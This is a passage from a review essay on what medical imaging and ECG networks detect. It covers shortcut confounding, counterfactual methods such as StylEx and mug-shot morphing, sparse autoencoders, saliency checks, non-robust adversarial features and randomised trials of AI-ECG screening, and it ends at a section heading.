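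A fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not prove that a network used a shortcut. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, lists many things that differ between hospitals, including the thickness of the tissue slice and the mix of patients. Any of them could make a genuine sign harder to detect. A better test is to find patients who have either the suspected cue or the outcome but not both, such as those with a BRAF mutation and a microsatellite-stable tumour, and check which one the prediction matches.

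The shortcut view is also more plausible for some outcomes than for others. Illness influences which ward a patient is on, which machine staff use and how urgently they use it, so a network could predict disease from the collection process in many ways. Men and women mostly attend the same eye clinics and are photographed with the same cameras, so a network has far fewer ways to predict sex from that process. Of the earlier cases, Hughes and colleagues' network for weak hearts fits the view best, because it did worse at outside sites while simpler models did not.

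## The view that the signal can be named, and the methods for naming it

Supporters of this view think that a network that predicts better than experts has already found a hypothesis, which scientists still have to put into words. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) argue for this view in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. Scientists test hypotheses carefully but come up with them by intuition, which is a search for patterns in what they happen to have seen. A network can search far more data. Its developers also check it on new cases, so the patterns it uses already have some evidence behind them, unlike a hunch.

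Researchers can do little with a pattern they can't describe. If they know only that judges are more likely to jail one set of defendants than another, they can't infer anything about other defendants. The claim that skin colour affects detention, by contrast, suggests further things to check, such as whether police treat people differently by day than at night, when skin colour is harder to see. Ludwig and Mullainathan also mention a network that predicts patients' pain from knee X-rays better than doctors can. Its predictions show that knees have defects medicine doesn't understand, but the researchers could not isolate them.

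In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, hope to find new signs of disease in this way. They also want to catch confounders, which is easier when the feature has a name. Matching and external validation can show that a network depends on something suspicious, but if the feature is identified as eye make-up, researchers can recognise the problem without data from a second hospital.

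### Why heat maps are not enough

Most attempts to explain an image network start with a heat map. A common method calculates how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly, then highlights the pixels that matter most. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that if the map highlights a cat's whiskers, a person still doesn't know whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog. Knowing the location also doesn't help when a feature is spread over the image. When Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, its heat map highlighted almost everything.

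Some heat maps also depend little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps each time. A map that shows what the network has learned should change completely when the learned weights are replaced. Maps made with the pixel-by-pixel method did change, as did those from GradCAM, which works from one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and needs no training.

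Later work weakened this result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noted that the test pictures mostly showed one object in the middle, which a saliency method might highlight even for an untrained network. They made pictures of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the check.

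In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that a map of pure noise also passes the 2018 test, because the noise is different each time. They then blurred parts of each picture in the order the maps ranked them and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided BackProp did better on this test than the pixel-by-pixel method, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

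Tests that remove parts of the image also have problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites an early test in which several kinds of heat map did little better than a random ranking of the pixels. It also cites later work showing that replacing the removed parts with a fixed value can distort the result.

The type of model also matters. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran three tests on heat maps of chest X-rays, one of which hid 256 patches of the image one at a time. Every medical vision-language model in the study, a type that responds to images in words, failed at least one test, while the ordinary X-ray classifiers used for comparison passed all three.

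A heat map of an ordinary classifier may well mark the right place, but this is easy to overinterpret. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that a map can fall on a tumour even when the network also uses evidence from elsewhere. In one collection of brain scans, the image outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour type.

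### StylEx: changing one thing at a time

StylEx, a method from Lang and colleagues, instead uses counterfactual images, which are generated versions of a real input altered just enough to change the model's prediction. A person can compare the versions and look for what differs. StylEx has four steps.

The first is to train a classifier, which is the network they want to explain. They then leave it unchanged.

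The second is to train an image generator. Usually, one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve until the images look realistic. Such a generator might still lose faint details that the classifier relies on, as Patlatzoglou and colleagues' autoencoder did with heartbeats. StylEx therefore also requires that the generator rebuild each real image it receives and that the classifier give the rebuilt image about the same score as the original.

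The third step is to find which of the generator's many internal settings affect the classifier's prediction. These settings control different aspects of the picture. A program raises and lowers each one by a fixed amount in many images and records how much the prediction changes. It keeps the settings that most often change the prediction by more than 0.15, and discards any whose effect changes direction from one image to another.

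Finally, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looks at images in which one setting at a time goes up or down. If everything changed at once, the most striking difference could hide the rest. A doctor describes what changed, and the whole panel discusses why it might help the prediction.

The team tried StylEx on eight tasks. The last column gives examples of what the panel saw as the predicted probability rose.

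| Image | Prediction | AUC | Change in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer reflection from the back of the eye |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Fainter blood vessels; thicker eyeliner |
| Front of the eye | High long-term blood sugar | 0.702 | Paler eyelid edge; thinner ring around the cornea |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.939 | More visible vessels in the choroid |
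| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower small arteries |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | Wider veins |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | Larger left ventricle; more prominent aorta; different exposure |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | More conspicuous bones; lower collarbones |

The team meant to use only classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, but those for smoking and blood sugar scored well below that.

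Many of the changes were signs doctors already knew. Spokes are typical of one kind of cataract, and earlier research had linked smoking to wider retinal veins and high blood pressure to narrower arteries. These results are mainly a check that the method can find real signs.

### Make-up, bedside X-rays and two possible discoveries

Women are more likely than men to wear eyeliner, and women of reproductive age often have low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Eyeliner itself does not affect haemoglobin. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, so the classifier had probably learned to predict low haemoglobin partly by detecting women.

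One feature linked to abnormal X-rays was how light or dark the image was. Lang and colleagues name underexposure in the abstract but overexposure in the results. Either way, the panel suspected that the link came from bedside X-rays, which are taken of sicker patients and vary more in quality.

The blood sugar result is subtler. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the prediction for high blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

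The collarbone feature probably also comes from bedside X-rays, in which the collarbones appear higher. Because American hospitals admit Black patients more often, the panel expected high collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, but they lowered it. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google post with the same title as the article, report a difference in racial mix that fits this result: Black patients made up a smaller share of the bedside X-rays in this collection than of the standing ones. In a hospital with a different mix, high collarbones could instead be associated with Black race.

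The bones also looked more conspicuous as the prediction of Black race grew stronger. Some studies report racial differences in average bone density, but the panel would not conclude that the cause was biological, since environment and nutrition may also play a part. Gichoya and colleagues' networks worked almost as well without the brightness that reveals dense bone, so they hardly relied on this feature.

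Two features may be new, including a paler eyelid edge in people with high blood sugar. The paleness could be a faint sign of disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes, but make-up or medicines could also explain it.

The other is that the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, are easier to see in men. Lang and colleagues say earlier research suggested the opposite, and wonder whether the men and women in UK Biobank differ in short-sightedness or pigment. But the finding fits the Japanese measurements, in which men's retinas were redder, as if more of the choroid showed through. Two very different methods, applied to different populations, both point to the choroid, which is better evidence than either result alone.

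The article gives no AUC for any single feature, so the share recovered is unknown. The descriptions also depended on only one ophthalmologist for all the eye images and one radiologist for the X-rays.

### What a mug shot predicts about a judge

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that researchers looking at altered images would see whatever they were inclined to see, as people do with inkblots. So they paid strangers to name the differences and counted how many agreed.

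They studied how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail people before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another offence. The data covered 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020, each with a mug shot. Judges jailed about 23% of the defendants in the cases used to build and test the models.

A network given only the mug shot predicted the judge's decision with an AUC of 0.625. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised this to 0.780, so the photograph alone achieved 45% of the full model's above-chance performance. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

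These predictions are about judges' decisions rather than defendants' future behavior. A rough calculation suggested that the link between faces and rearrest was too weak to justify the judges' decisions, though nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

To find out what the network used, the two economists trained an image generator on mug shots. They then morphed generated faces, altering them in small steps to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. The generator keeps each step realistic. If a program adjusts the pixels directly, the prediction changes but the picture stops looking like a face. Morphing raised one face's predicted chance of jail from 13% to 41%. Other researchers have morphed electrocardiograms.

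The researchers first checked the procedure on age. People who saw pairs of faces morphed to look younger or older picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

In a test of jail decisions, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of morphed faces, guessed which person the judge would detain, and learned the answer after each guess. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. On pairs of real mug shots matched for sex, race and age, other people were right only 51.4% of the time, even after practice. When people were asked what differed between the morphed faces, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group of 343 people then rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming, and the network tended to give better-groomed defendants a lower chance of jail.

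In a second round, the economists trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants with equal grooming scores, so that it could not rely on grooming again. They then morphed faces to change its predictions, and this time about 22% of the comments described a wider, fuller or heavier face. Heavy-faced defendants, like well-groomed ones, were less likely to go to jail.

### How much of the network the two names explain

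All the figures in the table come from the same 9,604 cases. The known features are sex, age, race and skin tone, plus strangers' ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each person looked.

| Predictor of the judge's decision | AUC | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Network on the mug shot | 0.625 | – |
| Known features | 0.586 | 69% |
| Well-groomed | 0.531 | 25% |
| Heavy-faced | 0.544 | 35% |
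| Both new features | 0.553 | 42% |
| Known features, people's guesses and both new features | 0.601 | 81% |

The two new features recover 42% on their own, but add at most 12 percentage points to what the known features already recover. They account for only 6% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the 42% overstates how much of the network they explain. The gap arises partly because, for weak predictors, the AUC's distance from 0.5 grows with the correlation, while explained variation grows with its square. The ratings also contain some information that the network missed, since heavy-facedness still helped to predict the judge's decision after the economists accounted for the network's score.

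The new features, the known features and people's guesses together account for 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the other 73% is probably random error unrelated to judges. Better measurement might also raise the share explained. Two people's grooming ratings of the same face correlated at only 0.14, and although the economists averaged about 11 ratings per face, the averages are still quite noisy.

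Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on. None mentioned the defendant's appearance apart from race. After looking at real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one something like a heavy face. Yet they predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the network did, with an AUC of 0.572 against 0.576 on the same 360 cases. Combining the two sets of predictions raised the AUC to 0.607, so the network used mostly different information from the staff.

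None of this proves that grooming affects judges' decisions. In an online experiment with randomly assigned faces and criminal records, participants playing the judge were more likely to jail defendants whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. But the participants were not judges, and the economists say only a field experiment could settle the question. Liang counts the study among several that together provide a proof of concept for finding simple theories with machine learning.

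### Sparse autoencoders

StylEx and morphing work with a network's inputs and outputs, while a sparse autoencoder works with its internal activity. The autoencoder is a second network that splits this activity into many units, few of them active at once. Researchers hope that each unit has one meaning. They first used sparse autoencoders to interpret language models, and have since applied them to models of proteins and genomes.

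As a model processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, x. *PairSAE* (2026), which applies the method to protein structures, gives a common form of the calculation:

h = σ(Ex + b₁)

x̂ = Dh + b₂

The first line turns x into a longer list, h, whose entries are the units. The function σ removes negative values, and a further constraint keeps most units at zero. The second line uses the few active units to produce x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts E, D, b₁ and b₂ to make the approximation as close as possible. A researcher can then collect the inputs that activate a unit and look for what they have in common.

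*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion weights. For each amino acid in a protein chain, the autoencoder turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 units, exactly 64 of which are active. The language model GPT-5 wrote a biological description of every unit. An earlier project, InterPLM, had found thousands of interpretable units in another protein model, including some for the places where other molecules bind.

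Like StylEx's cataract spokes, these matches are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that the method can find something new. Eleven familiar categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, cover 98% of GPT-5's descriptions. If a unit responded to something biologists have no word for, a labeller that has to describe every unit might put it in the closest known category.

*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns. A description of a unit is only a guess about biology until somebody tests it in the laboratory, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that mechanisms found inside a model cannot replace such tests. Protein design suits such testing because a laboratory can make the protein and see whether it works. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) applies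 sparse autoencoders to protein design problems with few measured examples.

### Somebody still has to find the words

All these methods require somebody to notice a difference and describe it. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that their procedure therefore cannot produce a wholly new concept, as gravity and probability once were. It can only combine existing ideas, such as looking tidy, or apply them in new ways. It also misses any feature that the image generator fails to reproduce, because the morphed faces do not show it.

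Lang and colleagues ran into this limit. Their method isolated features that affected the prediction, but some of them remained unnamed. In some of the animations, the experts could see that something was changing but could not clearly describe or explain it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan suggested that language models might take over the naming, as GPT-5 did for the protein units. This would help when people overlook a difference or tire of searching for one, but less when the difference has no short description.

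## The view that the signal is many weak cues with no short description

StylEx and face morphing both search for differences that people can put into words, and both left part of the prediction unexplained. Supporters of a third view would expect this, because a network can add up hundreds of real differences that are each too slight to be worth naming. An accurate description of what the network uses would then be a long list of measurements and their weights.

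Training does not favor short rules. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. Doctors need a few strong signs because nobody can weigh a hundred measurements by eye. But men and women, or sick and healthy people, may differ in many weak ways rather than a few strong ones.

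### Adding up weak cues

Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in men and in women, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The √2 is there because a comparison of two people includes the variation of both. If d is 0.25, the AUC is 0.57, which is too weak for anyone to notice in a clinic.

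Cues that vary independently among people of the same sex combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

combined d = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

Delavari and colleagues confirmed five differences between men's and women's retinas on new photographs. The effect sizes were 0.299 for the number of points where vessels fork or end, 0.272 for the number of vessel branches, 0.243 for the brightness of the area around the optic disc, 0.206 for total vessel length, and 0.194 for the share of one retinal quadrant covered by vessels. The five differences have a combined effect size of 0.55, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.65. The Google network's AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a combined effect size of about 2.66.

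| AUC | Combined d | Independent cues needed, d = 0.25 each | Independent cues needed, d = 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 23 | 142 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 53 | 328 |
| 0.97 | 2.66 | 113 | 707 |

Delavari and colleagues did not combine their effects in this way. The calculation shows that a long list could produce such a score, but not that the network uses one. Even the AUC of 0.65 is probably too high, because the number of forks, the number of branches and the total length all come from one tracing of the vessels and so measure nearly the same thing. Counting the three as one effect, using the largest of their values, lowers the AUC to 0.62.

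Independence matters even more when the list of cues is long. If every cue has a d of 0.25 and any two have a correlation of 0.1 among people of the same sex, 113 cues give an AUC of only 0.70, and adding more such cues would not raise it above about 0.71. Measurements of a single eye are likely to be correlated. But correlation can also help. If two parts of the retina get brighter and darker together across photographs, and only one of them differs between the sexes, subtracting one from the other removes the shared variation and makes the sex difference clearer. A network that did this might need far fewer than 113 cues.

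If the view is right, networks should also need a lot of data, because slight differences are hard to tell from chance. It takes about 600 photographs for a difference of 0.25 to be three times its sampling error, and about 14,000 for a difference of 0.05. In the comparison Delavari and colleagues give, the AUC for sex rises with the number of training photographs, from 0.72 with 1,746 to 0.93 with 173,819 and 0.97 with nearly 1.8 million. However, Gerrits and colleagues also reached 0.97 with only 3,000 people, which counts against the idea that most of the cues are very faint.

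By the same arithmetic, a short list of measurements can recover most of a network's AUC while leaving out about half of the evidence the network uses. In Hughes and colleagues' study, five measurements recovered 82% of the network's performance at detecting weak hearts. If the scores follow bell curves, the measurements' AUC of 0.86 is what 37 independent cues of size 0.25 would produce, while the network's AUC of 0.94 would require 77.

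### Cues that people cannot perceive

A person with the right instruments could check each item on a list of vessel lengths and colours, but some researchers think networks also use patterns people can't perceive. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how weak cues could produce this vulnerability. Its mathematical model has one strong feature, which gives the right answer 95% of the time, and many very weak ones. If there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other with a standard deviation of 1, then each is right 51.2% of the time. Their average is right 99.9% of the time, so a network trained for accuracy will rely on them. But shifting every weak feature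 by 0.06 towards the wrong class makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time, even though each change is tiny compared with the feature's ordinary variation. In the paper's tests of simple classifiers on pictures of handwritten digits, including weaker features likewise raised accuracy and lowered resistance to such changes.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain patterns of this kind. They call a feature useful if its value correlates with the right answer, and robust if the correlation survives the worst small change anyone could make to the picture. With the answer y written as +1 or −1, the feature as f(x) and the change as δ, the two conditions are:

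useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

The team altered each photograph in a labelled set very slightly, until an ordinary network put it in a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The team trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. They chose the new classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. Under the fixed rule, a network that relied on what was visible in the pictures would learn the wrong answers.

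| Training pictures | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The new networks had learned to recognise real cats from changes that no person could see. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that ordinary photographs contain predictive patterns that look like noise to people, and that networks use them even when visible features are available. They argue that no explanation of a model that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

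These were everyday photographs, not medical images. In the closest medical parallel, Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could still predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists no longer recognised them as X-rays.

### Real patterns or artefacts

A pattern that predicts well on new data is not random noise, but it may not be a feature of the thing in the picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that it could instead be an artefact, something the method of observation adds. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the sun was and how bright it was, even though there was no flare in the scene. Someone can use the flare to locate the sun but would be wrong to take it for an object.

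Buckner also warns against calling a pattern an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to humans. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand why a mating display works. Buckner speculates that protein-folding networks may likewise depend on real patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids.

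Buckner proposes two ways to tell whether a pattern is real or a product of the method that found it. If very different methods all find the same pattern, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them. And if changing the pattern changes the thing being studied, as altering part of a protein might change its fold, the pattern is probably real. Buckner also draws on a distinction from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Some fragile features are groups of weak cues that become dependable when combined, and Buckner thinks a mature science might keep those. Others are a dependable feature mixed with a useless one, and a scientist could replace them with the dependable feature.

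Later work has narrowed what the 2019 experiment shows. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reports that the altered pictures also contained faint traces of visible features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. These traces can't explain the result of the fixed-rule version, where they point to the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes adversarial examples that do not fool other networks and that other networks learn nothing from. So some adversarial examples are only faults in a single network, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

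In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues in effect ran the first of Buckner's tests. They made pictures that contained only the noise-like patterns and trained networks on them in several ways, including methods that use no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then measured how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using what each network had learned, relative to a network trained the same way on normal pictures. With the worst of the methods, the noise-like patterns scored 0.307 on CIFAR-10 and the robust features 0.791. Li and colleagues call the noise-like patterns shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This is evidence for the artefact reading but not proof, because a network that learns by filling in pictures is unlikely to keep a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting a label, even if the pattern is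 real.

Another explanation is that the noise arises in the network rather than the picture. Networks seem to store more features than they have separate directions for, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. Slightly activating many unrelated features can then add up to a false reading of another one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the altered pictures look like noise because they mix many features in this way, and that other networks can learn from them because those features are useful. If so, the features might be ordinary ones with names. Gorton and Lewis showed that more superposition makes small artificial networks easier to fool, but they could not test this in a full-sized network. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that superposition is enough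 to make a network vulnerable but is not required.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images that a network confidently classifies as a cat, including ones that no camera would take. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. Nearly all of them look like static. It seems unlikely that they all share some real property of cats that people miss. But networks trained on the altered pictures learned to recognise real cats, so at least some of the invisible patterns must carry information about cats.

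### Many differences with one cause

A long list of real differences may have a short explanation. Men's and women's faces differ slightly in the brow, the jaw, the nose and many of the distances between them. Many of these differences follow from a few growth processes, such as the extra growth of bone in boys' faces at puberty. Someone who measured the differences without knowing how faces grow might conclude that the sexes differ in a hundred unrelated ways.

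The differences in the retina could also have a shared cause, such as the effect of sex hormones on blood vessels. Some evidence supports a cause of this kind, since both electrocardiograms and Yamashita and colleagues' retinal measurements seem to predict sex better from around puberty onward, though the retinal evidence is weak.

A shared cause would also explain why cues are correlated. If many cues are noisy readings of one quantity, adding more of them brings the AUC closer to what a perfect measurement of that quantity would give, but never beyond it. The limit of 0.71 in the earlier example is of this kind. A network that adds up hundreds of cues may therefore be measuring a single quantity accurately.

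Naming a cause such as hormones gives researchers a testable hypothesis, even though it does not tell an ophthalmologist which feature to look for in a photograph. If hormones are the cause, hormone treatment should gradually change the sex that a network predicts.

### Telling a long list from an unfound name

A signal spread over the whole image can be evidence against many weak cues, though it is often taken as evidence for them. If a chest X-ray contained independent cues to race, spread evenly, one ninth of the image would have one ninth of the cues and a third of the combined d (the standardized difference between groups), so an AUC of 0.97 would fall to about 0.73. Gichoya and colleagues found that one ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. This result fits a single property repeated throughout the image, such as a texture or a machine setting, much better than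 it fits many separate cues.

Researchers can also change one thing at a time, but a method that looks for large effects will miss a long list of weak cues. StylEx keeps only settings that often change the prediction by more than 0.15. In a list of 113 independent cues of size 0.25, moving one cue by a full standard deviation would raise a prediction only from 50% to 56%, too little to pass that threshold. The features that StylEx found for sex in the retina must therefore be stronger, or each setting must change several weak cues together. In either case, we don't know how many weaker cues the method discarded.

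Adding named measurements one by one to a simple model would be more informative. If the signal is many weak cues, the AUC should rise slightly with each addition. If it is one strong sign that nobody has found, the AUC should level off well below the network's, then jump when somebody measures that sign. In Yamashita and colleagues' first study, the other 38 measurements added little predictive power beyond blue intensity beside the optic disc, which looks more like levelling off. But the study trained its model on only 112 eyes, too few to weight 39 measurements well, so a larger study could still find a gradual rise.

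To test whether a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, researchers could train it on pictures altered to fool it, which discourages it from using fragile features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried this kind of training on small artificial networks that had to reproduce 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, and the networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. If a retinal network trained this way still predicted sex with an AUC near 0.97, it could not be relying much on fragile patterns, and the search for a visible sign would look more promising. A large drop would be harder to interpret, because this training also removes weak cues that a person could measure.

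## The view that a name is not needed if the predictions hold up

Some doctors and philosophers think it matters little what a model uses, as long as somebody has tested its predictions on the kind of patients it is meant for. Doctors have often relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have long prescribed lithium to stabilize people's moods although nobody is sure why it does.

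Relying on theory, by contrast, has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. More of those people got lung cancer, and more died, than in the comparison group.

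Supporters of this view conclude that regulators should treat a model like a drug, approving it for the uses in which it has proved accurate and discouraging all others. They argue that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while the ECG signal that a network receives may differ with the make of the machine. Naming something also requires much less knowledge than explaining its mechanism. People could recognise a fever long before they knew what caused it, so medicine's success without known mechanisms doesn't show that it can do without names.

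### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, doctors are justified in believing a model's results if the process behind them is reliable, even if nobody follows the calculation. A process is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing results with known answers, checking that they aren't an artefact of the model's simplifications, looking at how well earlier systems worked, and asking experts.

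Some who hold this view also argue that explanations don't remove the need for trust. If a second program explains a network's diagnosis of skin cancer by pointing to the mole's size, shape and colour, the doctor has to trust the second program, which may have left out something important. This is a good argument against relying on heat maps alone, but it is weaker against named features. A doctor can measure the height of a T wave on a printed ECG without trusting any program, although the measurement won't show whether the network uses that height.

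Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable prediction is enough to justify a treatment. If a model predicts that a premature baby is at risk of a serious infection, doctors who believe the prediction could still disagree about what to do. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

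Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, come to a similar position by examining explanation methods, whose failures can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation instead, and caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues, who say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding". These criticisms concern current methods and would not apply to a sign that people had found and tested for themselves.

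### What happened when doctors saw the predictions

An accurate model may still not help patients, because doctors may ignore a correct warning or already know about the danger. The best test of whether it helps is a randomised trial, in which doctors see the predictions only for randomly chosen patients.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports on EAGLE, a trial unrelated to the lung cancer model of the same name. The trial tested the Mayo Clinic's network for detecting weak hearts with 120 primary care teams, about half of which received the predictions. The patients were adults without known heart failure who had an ECG as part of ordinary care. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result triggered an email suggesting an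 ultrasound scan of the heart (an echocardiogram). Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor explained why not got further emails.

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 2025) ran a similar trial at a Taipei hospital, among inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists. A third trial used an ECG network and a digital stethoscope to look for weak hearts in Nigerian women during pregnancy or after birth. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* gives its results.

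The most ambitious trial, also in Taiwan, aimed to prevent deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a network that used hospital patients' ECGs to estimate their risk of dying and alerted their doctors when the risk was high.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With predictions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, United States | 22,641 | Weak heart newly diagnosed within 90 days | 2.1% | 1.6% |
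| Inpatients, Taipei | 13,631 | Weak heart newly diagnosed within 30 days | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Inpatients, Taipei | 13,631 | Death within 30 days | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Pregnancy and after birth, Nigeria | 1,232 | Weak heart detected | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Alerts about risk of death, Taiwan | 15,965 | Death within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |

In the trials, a heart counted as weak if its ejection fraction was about 50% or less, which includes much milder cases than the 35% cutoff in the original Mayo study.

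In EAGLE, the network flagged 6% of patients. Doctors who saw the predictions sent 49.6% of their flagged patients for an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% for doctors who did not. They diagnosed a weak heart in 19.5% of their flagged patients, compared with 14.5% in the other group. If every diagnosis came from a scan, 38% to 39% of the scanned patients had a weak heart in both groups. The extra diagnoses therefore came from scanning more of the flagged patients, and the repeated emails may have helped.

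In the Taipei trial, doctors who saw the alerts found more cases without scanning more people. They scanned 37% of their high-risk patients and found a weak heart in 34.2% of those scans. The other doctors scanned 43% of theirs and found a weak heart in 20.2% of those scans. High-risk patients whose doctors saw the alerts were also more likely to see a cardiologist (29.3% against 23.5%), which may explain why their doctors chose better which patients to scan. However, Tsai and colleagues decided to compare consultations only after looking at the data.

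Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled the three trials that looked for weak hearts. The predictions raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or about one extra case for every 204 people screened. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as high in their text but low in their summary table. The lower rating seems fairer because doctors knew which patients had predictions. Also, in Nigeria everyone in the network's group had an echocardiogram regardless of its prediction, which alone could have raised the number of cases found.

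More diagnoses don't necessarily make patients healthier. The review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taipei trial was designed to show a benefit to patients.

### Fewer deaths, for reasons nobody has established

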